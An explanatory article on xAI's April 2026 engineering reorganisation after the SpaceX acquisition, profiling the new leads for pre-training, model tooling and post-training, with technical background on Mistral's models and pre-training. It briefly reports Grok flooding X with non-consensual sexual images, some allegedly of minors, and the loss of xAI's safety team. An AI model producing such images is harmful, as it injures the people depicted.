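# xAI's April 2026 appointments of Devendra Chaplot, Aman Madaan and Aditya Gupta

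## What was happening at xAI before the appointments?

xAI is an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023 with eleven others, most of them AI researchers. Its main product is Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them, which reaches many of its users through X, the social network formerly called Twitter. In April 2026 Michael Nicolls, an executive from Musk's rocket company SpaceX who had newly taken charge of xAI, reorganised its engineers. Devendra Chaplot was to lead pre-training, Aman Madaan "model factory and tooling", and Aditya Gupta post-training and reinforcement learning. They took these jobs at a company that had changed owner two months earlier and had just lost the last of its founding team apart from Musk. (The company became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceXSI in October, but at the time of these events it was still xAI.)

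### The stages of training

Two of the three job titles refer to stages in making a large AI model. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage, in which a model learns general patterns by predicting data such as text, code or images. Post-training comes later and trains the model to follow instructions, reason and do useful work. Laboratories use reinforcement learning heavily in post-training. The model produces answers or actions and is adjusted towards those that score well.

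Laboratories tend to give these stages separate leaders because the work differs. A big pre-training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a bad choice of data may not show until much of that time has passed. Post-training involves many shorter rounds, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a good answer and building tests to measure it. The stages also overlap, since one team can refine the current model while another trains its successor, so someone has to divide the chips between them.

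### The sale to SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, paying entirely in shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). xAI had absorbed X in March 2025, so SpaceX acquired the social network too. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, SpaceX treated the purchase as a transaction between entities under common control, so the $250 billion is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

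Musk said the purpose of the acquisition was to build orbital data centres, which are satellites carrying AI chips. He expects them to be the cheapest source of computing power. According to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), sceptics pointed out that the merger also helped to pay for xAI's enormous needs for chips, electricity and buildings. SpaceX expected to begin deploying the satellites in 2028 at the earliest, so they could not have helped the April appointees. But xAI already had Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which The Next Web described as holding more than 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a shortage of hardware was not the obvious problem.

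The sale also tied xAI to SpaceX's stock market listing. SpaceX filed confidentially with the US securities regulator on 1 April and publicly on 20 May, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported. Its shares began trading on 12 June after an offering that raised $75 billion, and the company ended that day worth around $2.2 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *What to Know About SpaceX’s Record-Breaking IPO* (2026). News of Nicolls's reorganisation came out on 8 April, a week after the confidential filing.

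That timing gave investors a reason to care who was running xAI's research. Nolan had suggested in February that further resignations might complicate the listing. The shareholder group SOC Investment Group later complained to the regulator that SpaceX's paperwork did not mention the exodus of co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

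### Four areas, divided by product

Nicolls's reorganisation was the second in two months. Musk had carried out the first himself, and he presented it to staff on 11 February, by the date in Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He divided the company into four areas:

- Grok's chatbot and voice product, including the main Grok model
- Coding
- Imagine, which generates images and video
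- Macrohard, a project to build a software company run by AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks on their own

Co-founders held at least two of the leading jobs. Guodong Zhang oversaw image generation, as Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported, and Toby Pohlen headed Macrohard. Madaan already had a role in the February structure.

The plan did not last long. Pohlen left about two weeks after Musk presented it, and Zhang announced his departure on 12 March. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Macrohard was on "pause" by the middle of that month. SpaceX still described Macrohard in its June prospectus as a platform it was "currently developing", so it had evidently not cancelled the project, or at least had not acknowledged doing so.

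All four areas were products or projects rather than stages of training. xAI had a pre-training team at the time, and its leader reported directly to Musk, but the four-part plan gives little idea of how that team divided its work among the products. In April, by contrast, Nicolls named leaders specifically for pre-training and post-training.

### The departure of the co-founders

Six of the eleven xAI founders other than Musk had left by 11 February, nine by 16 March, and all eleven by 28 March. Press counts of the founding team differ by one because some include Musk. Nolan wrote on 11 February that six of the "original 12" had gone, while Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in March that nine of the eleven "not named Musk" had left.

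Some of the dates are less certain. Nolan put Christian Szegedy's exit in February 2025, but Wayt, in *Elon Musk's xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent*, put it in May. Nolan dated Tony Wu's announcement to 9 February 2026, and The Next Web dated it to 10 February. The 26 February date for Pohlen is less reliable because it comes from AI Directory's *Most xAI original co-founders have left since 2023* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting.

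| Co-founder | Left xAI | Job left vacant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Mid-2024 | Overseeing infrastructure | Nolan |
| Christian Szegedy | February or May 2025 | Researcher | Nolan; Wayt |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Chief engineer | Nolan; The Next Web |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Researcher | Nolan |
| Tony Wu | 9 or 10 February 2026 | Head of the reasoning team | Nolan; The Next Web |
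| Jimmy Ba | 10 February 2026 | Head of research and safety | Nolan |
| Toby Pohlen | 26 February 2026 | Head of Macrohard | AI Directory; Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Zihang Dai | Mid-March 2026 | Researcher | AI Directory |
| Guodong Zhang | 12 March 2026 (announced) | Overseeing image generation | Bloomberg |
| Manuel Kroiss | Late March 2026 | Head of pre-training | The Next Web |
| Ross Nordeen | 27 March 2026 | Musk's "right-hand operator" | The Next Web |

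Seven of the eleven co-founders left in the eight weeks after SpaceX bought the company. They took a good deal of experience with them. Ba, for example, had co-written the 2014 paper on Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a model during training. About a dozen senior engineers also left, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. On the day Zhang announced his exit, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it.

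Kroiss is the most important name in the table for the April appointments. He led pre-training until he left, so Chaplot was filling a job that had only just become vacant. The evidence comes from a single outlet, Business Insider, whose reporting The Next Web repeated. VibeHub Media's *Elon Musk's last co-founder reportedly leaves xAI*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, also drew on that reporting and added that Kroiss had reported directly to Musk. On 25 March, two weeks before its report on Nicolls's new structure, Business Insider reported that Kroiss had told people he was leaving.

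The other two April jobs have no such clear predecessor among the founders. Wu's reasoning team probably did post-training work, since laboratories commonly use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. Kosic's infrastructure job partly overlapped with "model factory and tooling", but he had left nearly two years earlier, and others must have done the work in between.

### Why they left

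Musk presented the February exits as part of a deliberate reorganisation that "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". At a staff meeting that month, he argued that some employees suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones, according to a New York Times report cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. The new structure was meant to make xAI faster. "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," he told staff, according to Bloomberg.

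Two anonymous former employees gave a different account to Field (2026) in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. The first said the company was "stuck in the catch-up phase". He said its engineers worked quickly but never produced a clear advance on what its rivals OpenAI or Anthropic had already released. He also said that leaders disagreed about which features mattered, that infighting sometimes delayed work, and that staff made many release decisions in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. The second complained that xAI took almost no risks on untried ideas. "If something hasn't been done before we're not going to do it," he said.

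Both men also raised safety concerns. The first said that xAI had let its safety team go and that little review remained beyond basic filters. Field noted that the organisation chart Musk shared in February showed no safety team. The second said Musk saw safety measures as a form of censorship. Their complaints followed a public scandal in late 2025, when, as Nolan recounted, Grok flooded X with sexual images of people who had not consented to them, including some that allegedly showed children. xAI said afterwards that it had changed Grok to block such images.

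There were also signs of strain over the pace of work. Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk’s xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Ba resigned after tensions in the technical team over demands to improve the models' performance. Il Sole 24 Ore, also drawing on the Financial Times, wrote that some staff thought the technical promises unrealistic. But neither Ba nor Wu gave a reason in his resignation post, so their reasons for leaving remain uncertain.

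Neither account covers every case, and some mixture of the two seems likely. Kosic, Szegedy and Babuschkin left well before the reorganisation, Kosic for OpenAI and Babuschkin to start a venture capital firm. Yang cited his health. Pohlen's departure is the hardest to explain by Musk's account, because Musk had only just put him in charge of Macrohard, and it is hard to believe the new structure had no room for him. As for the other account, at least one of Field's two sources had left before the restructuring and could not have seen from inside how Musk chose whom to part with. The Information later counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had left the Grok teams since the acquisition, through layoffs, firings and voluntary departures.

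The merger with SpaceX gave xAI's shareholders, including employees with equity, shares in a much larger company that was about to list, which made it easier for those employees to leave. The Decoder reported that several of those who left were using money from the merger to start their own companies. This weakens The Next Web's argument that xAI's troubles must be organisational because people were leaving just as the company gained a $250 billion valuation and access to SpaceX's resources. Vahid Kazemi, who was starting something new, said he left out of boredom, writing on X that all the AI laboratories were "building the exact same thing".

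## What did the April memo announce, and who got which team?

Nicolls announced the new structure in a memo to xAI's staff in the second week of April 2026. He wrote that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors and was acting to catch up as quickly as possible. The changes took effect at once, although xAI was still working on job titles that would better describe people's work. Nearly all the public information about the memo comes from Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, published on 8 April. Its reporter had seen the memo, quoted a few phrases and paraphrased the rest.

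The memo was blunt for a company whose owner was about to sell shares to the public. Nicolls also called the training performance of xAI's computing systems "embarrassingly low". He was probably repeating a view that many people at xAI held, since Musk and at least one former employee had already said much the same, though a new manager does have some reason to stress the problems he inherits, because any later improvement then counts in his favour.

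### Michael Nicolls

Nicolls came from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. MWC Barcelona's *Michael Nicolls*, a speaker biography for a telecoms conference, lists him as senior vice president for Starlink, in charge of a network of more than 10,000 satellites. He is an electrical engineer with three degrees from Cornell. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Michael Nicolls*, a US government biography, he developed radars for studying the upper atmosphere at the research institute SRI International. He then co-founded LeoLabs, where he was chief technical officer and led work on radar tracking for space safety. He was at SpaceX by November 2020, according to The Org's *Michael Nicolls*.

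None of these biographies lists work on training AI models. Nicolls knew how to run a large engineering organisation that builds and operates complicated systems, and Musk may have wanted that. But Nicolls would have had to rely on people such as Chaplot and Gupta for research judgements, for example whether to continue a disappointing training run.

Business Insider reported that Nicolls had become president of xAI, but its source was one unnamed person with knowledge of the change, not the memo. The Information wrote that he was "now in charge of xAI" in a guide to executives at the two companies, last updated on 7 May. This supports the claim that he leads xAI but doesn't confirm his exact title.

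He was also one of several SpaceX executives who helped run xAI. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president and chief operating officer, had formally helped oversee xAI's operations since the merger, according to *Meet the SpaceX insiders Elon Musk trusts* (Lazarus, 2026). Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, took over xAI's finances in February, and xAI's own finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, left in April. Brian Bjelde, a SpaceX human resources executive, had taken on the same work at xAI and X in November 2025, before the merger.

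Business Insider reported that Musk had at times managed dozens of people at xAI directly. Putting Nicolls between him and the team leaders would presumably have reduced that number, but Business Insider did not report whom the new leaders would answer to, and Musk could still have dealt with them himself.

### The new structure

Business Insider named eleven people as leaders of nine teams. It gave earlier employers for most of them, but not for Gupta, whose career appears in *3 Indian-Origin Engineers Get Top Leadership Roles At Elon Musk’s xAI* (Kanchwala, 2026). A dash in the table means neither article named an earlier employer.

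| Team | Leader | Previous employer |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Devendra Chaplot | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Model factory and tooling | Aman Madaan | – |
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | Aditya Gupta | Essential AI |
| Post-training for Grok Code | Beibin Li | Microsoft and Meta |
| Video and image training | Xuhui Jia | Google DeepMind |
| Video and image training | Yukun Zhu | – |
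| Product (Grok Main, Grok Voice and Grok Imagine) | Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg | Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool |
| Physical infrastructure | Jake Palmer | – |
| Compute infrastructure | Daniel Dueri | SpaceX |
| Data | Matt Monson | SpaceX |

The word "previous" is slightly misleading for Monson and Dueri. Monson apparently took on xAI's data team while remaining director of Starlink software, and Dueri's LinkedIn profile still listed him as SpaceX's director of software engineering. Monson had presumably worked under Nicolls at Starlink, so Nicolls was giving the data team to someone he knew well.

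People with a background in AI research or engineering led model training, while SpaceX engineers took computing and data. This was a sensible use of the available staff, since running a large computer system is closer to Starlink's work than choosing a training method is. Giving them data is more doubtful, because deciding which text or code will improve a model takes research judgement as well as good software.

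The structure also differed from the four areas Musk described in February. In April, one product team ran the main chatbot, voice and image generation, while most of the other teams each covered a kind of technical work. Coding remained a separate area within Li's post-training job, but Business Insider named no leader for a coding product, the agent project Macrohard or safety.

Those gaps are weak evidence that nobody held the jobs, because Business Insider's April list was probably incomplete. It did not mention Diego Pasini, for instance. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026), he ran xAI's "human data" team until June, when Starlink engineer Jack Garabedian replaced him. The team included hundreds of experts who helped train Grok in subjects from finance to science. Pasini may have reported to Monson, or Nicolls may have left his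 team unchanged.

### Where the three jobs met the others

**Gupta** shared post-training with Li, who had the part for Grok Code, so Kanchwala described Gupta's share as "general post-training". (Business Insider mentioned coding assistance when explaining what post-training is for, but it was probably not describing Gupta's duties.) This was a large exclusion, because coding is one of the most valuable uses of AI models. It also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can run the model's code and check whether it works.

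The split would have required some coordination. If xAI wanted a single model for both conversation and coding, Gupta and Li would have had to agree on how to combine their training, since teaching a model one skill can make it worse at another. With two models, they could have worked more independently but would have competed for the same chips. Milich and Ginsberg ran the products that would use Gupta's work, so they had an interest in what he chose to improve.

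**Madaan** had the least clearly defined job of the three. Business Insider described it as covering the infrastructure, data pipelines and training workflows used to develop models. But Palmer had physical infrastructure, Dueri had compute infrastructure and Monson had data. A plausible reading is that Palmer looked after buildings and power, Dueri kept the chips working as a system, Monson obtained and selected the data, and Madaan's team built the software that researchers used to feed in the data and run their training. Business Insider did not report how Nicolls divided these responsibilities. They are hard to separate in practice, since faulty machines, a slow supply of data or inefficient code can all slow a training run, and three different people were responsible for those.

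Monson's and Pasini's teams also handled data for Grok, so Madaan did not control all of it. Pasini's experts supplied material quite different from the text and code that labs collect in bulk.

**Chaplot** led pre-training, but he depended on Dueri for chips, Monson for data and Madaan for working tools. Gupta would then build on the model Chaplot produced. Jia and Zhu were responsible for video and image training, which limited Chaplot's area. They probably handled the models that generate pictures and video, leaving him with the main Grok model. The boundary is uncertain because laboratories often include images when pre-training a chatbot so that it can understand pictures as well as text.

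It is also unclear whom Chaplot replaced. Business Insider reported in March that Manuel Kroiss ran pre-training, but in April it said he had led Grok Code. He could have done both, or moved from one to the other. If coding was his main job by the end, Li came closer than Chaplot to being his successor, and the link between Kroiss's exit and Chaplot's appointment is weaker than it looks from the March reports alone.

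### Were these promotions?

"Promotion" fits Gupta best. According to Kanchwala, he joined xAI in January 2025 after a year and a half at Essential AI and nearly four years at Google. Taking charge of general post-training fifteen months later was most likely a step up, but neither Kanchwala nor Business Insider gave his previous position at xAI, and he might already have been leading much of the same work.

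Madaan was already a leader in the February structure, and Nicolls moved him to a new area. It is hard to judge whether this was a promotion without knowing how many people he managed before and after. The "model factory and tooling" team could be small despite its broad name.

Chaplot had joined xAI in March, less than six weeks before Business Insider published its report. xAI may have recruited him to run pre-training, or it may have hired him for a different job and given him this one when others left. He was not the only newcomer whom Nicolls put in charge of an important team, since Milich and Ginsberg had also joined in March. "Appointment" is the safer word for Chaplot, Madaan and Gupta, particularly as xAI had not finished deciding on titles.

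### How reliable is the coverage?

Business Insider's report is good evidence for what Nicolls told his staff. The reporter had seen the memo, quoted from it and named a person for each team, details that xAI could easily have denied if they were wrong. An xAI spokesperson did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The lack of a reply is weak evidence either way, since SpaceX had filed confidentially for its listing a week earlier and companies in that position tend to be careful with the press.

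The article misspelled Ginsberg's name as "Ginsburg" and said SpaceX was expected to file for an offering when it had already filed confidentially. Neither error affects the list of appointments. A more serious limitation is that the memo shows only what a manager intended, not how much control Chaplot, Madaan or Gupta had in practice or whether their colleagues respected the new boundaries.

Later reporting supports parts of the account. The Information confirmed that Nicolls was in charge, and Garabedian's appointment in June is consistent with SpaceX engineers taking over xAI's teams. But these reports do not independently confirm which teams the three men got. Most of the articles that named them in April repeated Business Insider's report, so they add little evidence.

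Several Indian outlets singled out Chaplot, Madaan and Gupta for their shared Indian origin. Kanchwala's 9 April article in the Free Press Journal, for example, ended by describing Indian engineering talent as "at the forefront of Musk's superintelligence ambitions". Grouping the three made some sense, since Business Insider had listed them first and their jobs covered much of the work of making Grok. But they were three of eleven leaders, and Kanchwala's article did not mention that Li led post-training for code or that SpaceX engineers led compute and data. It also described Madaan's job as the "plumbing" that keeps training infrastructure running, which credits him with much of the work Business Insider assigned to Dueri.

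The article is more useful on the men's careers. It credits their photographs to LinkedIn, and the employment dates probably come from there too. LinkedIn profiles are usually reliable about where and when someone worked, but people write their own and may exaggerate what they did.

Kanchwala also wrote, as did some other outlets, that xAI was preparing to merge with SpaceX, but the merger had happened two months earlier. The Star's *Musk reorganises xAI after SpaceX merger* (2026) had described even the first reorganisation as coming after it, and Kanchwala's own last sentence refers to xAI's "acquisition by SpaceX" as a past event. The confusion may have come from Business Insider, which used the phrase "as it merges with SpaceX" for the continuing integration of the two companies but stated elsewhere in the article that SpaceX had acquired xAI earlier in the year. The mistake suggests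 that an independent xAI was choosing its leaders ahead of a sale, when SpaceX already owned the company and a SpaceX executive was assigning the jobs.

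## Who is Devendra Chaplot, and what does leading pre-training involve?

Devendra Singh Chaplot is an Indian AI researcher who started in robotics and moved to language models in 2023. Most of the dates below come from his personal website, where he kept a log of his work until early 2025.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | Graduated in computer science and engineering from IIT Bombay |
| Probably 2014–2015 | About a year at Samsung Electronics in South Korea |
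| March 2021 | Defended his PhD in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University |
| April 2021 | Became a research scientist at Facebook AI Research |
| 2023 | Joined Mistral AI, a new French company |
| February 2025 | Joined Thinking Machines Lab |
| 13 or 14 March 2026 | Announced that he was joining SpaceX and xAI |

Mira Murati started Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI, where she had been chief technology officer. Chaplot was one of several early members to leave the lab. Three others had returned to OpenAI in January, The Next Web reported on 21 April 2026.

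The last date is uncertain, probably because of time zones. NewsX's *Who Is Devendra Singh Chaplot* reproduced his post on X with the date 13 March, while FinTech Weekly's *xAI's Superintelligence Push Just Got a Co-Founder of Mistral AI* dated it 14 March. Both dates fall within two days of Musk's remark that xAI "was not built right".

Chaplot wrote that he would be "working closely with Elon and team to build superintelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Elon Musk welcomes IIT Bombay graduate Devendra Singh Chaplot to xAI team*. He did not mention pre-training. FinTech Weekly wrote that he would work on training Grok, which is closer to the job he got. News that Manuel Kroiss was leaving came out only on 25 March, so if xAI hired Chaplot to replace him, it had planned the change before then.

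### Was he a co-founder of Mistral?

Chaplot was not a founder of Mistral AI, although FinTech Weekly called him one in its headline. Mistral's company page lists only Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix as founders. Chaplot does not seem to have claimed the title either. On his website he put himself in Mistral's "Founding Team", and his title in a short biography from his years there was "Research Scientist at Mistral AI". In a March 2026 post, he also referred to the "founding teams" of Mistral and Thinking Machines.

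It is fair to describe Chaplot as part of Mistral's "founding team", although the term has no fixed meaning. Mistral says its first employee started on 5 June 2023. Chaplot helped train Mistral 7B, which the company released on 27 September, so he must have joined within its first few months. Mistral did not reach 100 employees until a year later.

He also knew Lample, one of the founders, well. The two had built an agent that learned to play the video game Doom and won a 2017 competition. Chaplot thanked Lample in his thesis as a close friend and mentor. Lample may well have brought him to Mistral, though neither man's published account of the company confirms it.

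### Teaching a robot to explore

In his 2021 PhD thesis, *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents*, Chaplot contrasted "digital intelligence", such as speech recognition and translation, with the "physical intelligence" that a machine needs to navigate the world. He used these terms again in March 2026, when he praised SpaceX and xAI for combining the two.

One chapter covers Active Neural SLAM, a system that lets a robot explore an unfamiliar building. SLAM stands for simultaneous localisation and mapping, which means drawing a map while tracking your position on it. The robot has a camera and unreliable motion sensors. It gets 1,000 steps, each a move of 25 cm or a turn of 10 degrees, to see as much of the floor as it can.

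Other researchers had trained a single neural network to turn camera images directly into movements. This took many millions of images, and the network still explored less well than older methods that needed no training. So Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Explore using Active Neural SLAM*, divided the problem into parts:

1. A learned mapper converts the camera image into a floor plan showing obstacles and explored areas. A second network corrects the estimate of the robot's position.
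2. A global policy studies the map and picks a distant goal.
3. An ordinary route-finding algorithm works out the shortest path to that goal and marks a point on it at most 25 cm from the robot.
4. A local policy looks at the current image and chooses the next movement towards that point.

They trained the global policy with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each new patch of floor the robot saw, and trained the local policy to imitate correct movements.

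The system covered an average of 94.8% of the accessible floor in 14 simulated buildings not used in training, compared with 78.9% for the best of the four single-network alternatives. In a second set of mostly larger buildings, the figures were 52.1% and 37.8%. A modified version won a 2019 navigation contest that drew more than 150 entries, although according to Chaplot's website it shared first place in one of the two tracks. The team also tried the system on a real robot in the living area of an apartment.

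Most of the improvement probably came from giving the robot an explicit map and a route-finder. When Chaplot and colleagues replaced the learned global policy with a simple rule to head for the nearest edge of the unexplored area, coverage fell only to 92.5%. The learned policy mattered more in the larger buildings among the 14, where it covered 86.2%, compared with 78.2% for the simple rule.

This is good evidence that Chaplot could lead a research project, since he was the first of only five authors. It is weaker evidence that he could do the xAI job. Pre-training a language model is close to the approach he had rejected for robots, in which one big network learns nearly everything from a huge amount of data. His reinforcement learning experience was closer to Gupta's job than to his own.

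### Mistral 7B and Mixtral

Chaplot's work at Mistral was much closer to pre-training. The two models described here are now old, but they show what his team was doing in 2023.

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most use an architecture called the transformer, which passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the token's representation using information from earlier tokens. If attention covers all the earlier tokens, doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation attention requires.

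Mistral 7B reduced that computation with sliding-window attention, in which each token drew only on the previous 4,096 tokens at each layer. Information could still travel further, because those tokens had drawn on earlier ones at the layer below. With 32 layers, the theoretical reach was 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 tokens, though a detail that has to pass through many layers may well get lost. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) reported in *Mistral 7B* that the method doubled the speed of attention on texts of 16,000 tokens.

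*Mistral 7B* (2023), Mistral AI's paper on its model, reports 7.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model outperformed Llama 2 13B, a Meta model nearly twice its size, on every benchmark Mistral tried. Its lead was tiny on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where it scored 69.9% to Llama's 69.6%. Mistral's researchers thought this was because a small model has less room to store facts.

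Mixtral 8x7B followed in December 2023. In an ordinary transformer, each layer also contains a block of parameters that processes every token. Mixtral had eight such blocks, called experts, in each layer. A small network called a router scored the experts for each token and sent the token to the two with the highest scores. The layer then added their outputs, weighted by the scores. The chosen experts could differ between tokens and between layers.

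"Expert" is a slightly misleading word here. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) found no obvious pattern in which experts handled which subjects. Biology and philosophy papers went to much the same experts. The router seemed to respond more to syntax, for example by sending the indentation in computer code to the same experts.

Mixtral had 47 billion parameters in total and used 13 billion for each token, so the active share was 13 ÷ 47, or about 28%. Two experts out of eight would be 25%. The difference arises because some parameters, such as those for attention, work on every token. If *e* is the number of parameters in the experts and *s* the number that all tokens share, both in billions, then:

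e + s = 47

e/4 + s = 13

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives ¾e = 34, so the experts held about 45.3 billion parameters and the shared parts about 1.7 billion. The model called "8x7B" had 47 billion parameters, not 56 billion, because the experts shared those parts.

Mixtral's design saved arithmetic but not memory, because a computer running it still had to hold all 47 billion parameters. Engineers also had to spread the tokens fairly evenly, or some chips would sit idle while others were overloaded. The results were good for the time. Mixtral scored 70.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 69.9% for Llama 2 70B, which used five times as many parameters per token. Mixtral led by much more in mathematics and coding, and lost on a few tests of common sense and reading.

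Mistral almost immediately went back to full attention, which Mixtral used over its 32,000-token limit. It kept the experts, but has since made the active share of parameters much smaller. Mistral Large 3 used 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters, about 6%, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Large 4 used 49 billion out of a trillion, or about 5%. Chaplot had left before Mistral released either of these Large models.

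Chaplot was one of 18 authors on the Mistral 7B paper and one of 26 on the Mixtral paper. Both lists are alphabetical by first name, so his position near the top doesn't show how much he contributed. He wrote on his website that he "worked on training" both models and Mistral Large. That could mean anything from designing the experiments to fixing the code that ran them.

### The work of a pre-training lead

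Business Insider did not give Chaplot's duties in any detail, so what follows is how the job usually works at a large laboratory.

**Choosing the data** comes first. The lead decides how much of the training text should be code, mathematics, scientific papers, ordinary web pages and so on, and how often the model should see the best material. With a fixed amount of training, more of one thing means less of another. For Mixtral, the Mistral team greatly increased the share of text in languages other than English. It then scored 70.9% on a French version of MMLU, against 64.3% for Llama 2 70B. (The two models differed in other ways, so the data cannot take all the credit.)

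The next decision is the model's **architecture and size**. A larger model usually learns more from the same text, but it costs more to train and more to run for every user. Jiang and colleagues criticised the field for focusing on training costs and neglecting running costs. Grok has many users, so running costs would have been a serious consideration for Chaplot.

The team cannot afford to try each option at full size. It trains a series of small models instead, measures how they improve as computing power increases, and **extrapolates**. The usual measure is the next-token loss. The model reads a text and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average penalty for the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came:

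L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, the sum runs over all N positions, and p is the probability the model gave to xₜ after reading everything before it. Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The penalties are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, and their average is 0.77. If a better model raises the second probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.54. The loss would be zero if the model gave every token a probability of 1, which is impossible for real text because people's writing is not fully predictable.

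Researchers measure the loss on text kept out of training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising the training text. They still rely on this measure. For example, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) cited the loss on unseen code that OpenAI reported for its models from GPT-3.5 onwards as evidence that pre-training was still producing gains.

Extrapolation can go wrong, though. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a start-up developing coding agents, gives results for training runs of four sizes, each using roughly ten times the computing power of the one before. On a private collection of code, the loss was 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte of text, a measure that allows comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently. The first two increases in computing power lowered the loss by 0.024 and 0.020, but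 the third lowered it by only 0.008. A simple curve drawn through the first three results would have predicted a lower loss for the fourth.

**The large run** comes next, and mistakes at this stage can waste a lot of computing time. Mistral trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, using 96,000 chip-hours a day. A flaw in the data that nobody noticed for a week would have wasted up to 672,000 chip-hours.

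During the run, the team watches for instability. The loss normally falls quickly at first and then slowly, but it can suddenly jump. Sometimes it recovers by itself. If it doesn't, engineers can go back to a saved copy of the model and skip the data that seemed to cause the jump, or make each parameter adjustment smaller. The cause may also be a faulty chip or a software bug. The lead has to decide whether to wait, go back or start again, often without knowing the cause.

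Finally, the lead **hands over the base model** to the post-training team. A base model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Mistral, for example, released the base version of Mixtral alongside an "Instruct" version that it had trained further on examples of instructions and on people's preferences between answers. Post-training may also expose weaknesses that resulted from the pre-training team's choices but that the loss did not reveal.

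### Did his record fit the job?

Chaplot had helped to train three language models at a company that released its first one sixteen weeks after hiring its first employee. Musk wanted xAI to move faster, so Chaplot's experience on a small team that worked at that speed must have been attractive.

According to AI Engineer, a conference that listed him as a speaker, Chaplot also set up Mistral's Palo Alto office and led the team behind Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large, two 2024 models that could interpret images as well as text. These models are the best evidence that he could take a model from plan to release. But Pixtral Large extended an existing language model, Mistral Large 2, so leading it was not the same as planning a language model's pre-training from the start. And at xAI, other people ran image and video training.

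His year at Thinking Machines is harder to assess. According to AI Engineer, he worked on Tinker, a service that lets outside developers train models on the company's systems. People mostly use it to adapt existing models, which is closer to post-training. He would have learned about training software there, but Madaan was responsible for that part of the work at xAI.

Chaplot's published record doesn't show him in sole charge of pre-training a large language model before April 2026. He may well have made pre-training decisions at Mistral, where a small team shared the work, but this is an inference from his having worked there. Colossus was also far larger than any system Mistral had in 2023, and some problems appear only at that scale.

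I don't think this was a strange appointment, because very few people have led pre-training at a top laboratory and most of them already have good jobs. xAI had also just lost Kroiss, and hiring an experienced newcomer was probably better than leaving the post empty. Time was the greater difficulty, because Chaplot was new to xAI's code, data and staff, a large run takes months to prepare and complete, and he had reportedly left by early May.

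## Who is Aman Madaan, and what does a "model factory" do?

Aman Madaan is an AI researcher whose PhD was about getting better answers from language models that were already trained. He worked in industry for four years before the PhD, and had been at xAI for about two years when Nicolls put him in charge of "model factory and tooling". Most of the dates below come from Stackforce's *Aman Madaan*, a third-party profile apparently copied from LinkedIn.

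| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | Master's degree in computer science and engineering at IIT Bombay |
| August 2015 – November 2017 | Visa |
| December 2017 – August 2019 | Oracle |
| August 2019 – March 2024 | Carnegie Mellon University, including a PhD at its Language Technologies Institute |
| Summers of 2022 and 2023 | Google, the second time on its Bard chatbot |
| October – December 2023 | Allen Institute for AI |
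| March 2024 | Joined xAI |

Stackforce is the only source for the date Madaan joined xAI, but the date is plausible because the same profile lists him as leaving Carnegie Mellon that month. Madaan confirms much of the rest on his website. He wrote his thesis under Yiming Yang on inference-time compute, which means using more computing power when a model answers a question to improve the answer.

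His earlier jobs were closer to the one he got in April. At Visa, he built models that produced daily recommendations for half a billion cardholders, covering more than 10,000 merchants. At Oracle, he worked on a platform for analysing how customers used its software. Like training systems, these systems depend on moving large amounts of data reliably, but they don't need thousands of chips to work in sync.

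### From Grok's main model to the factory

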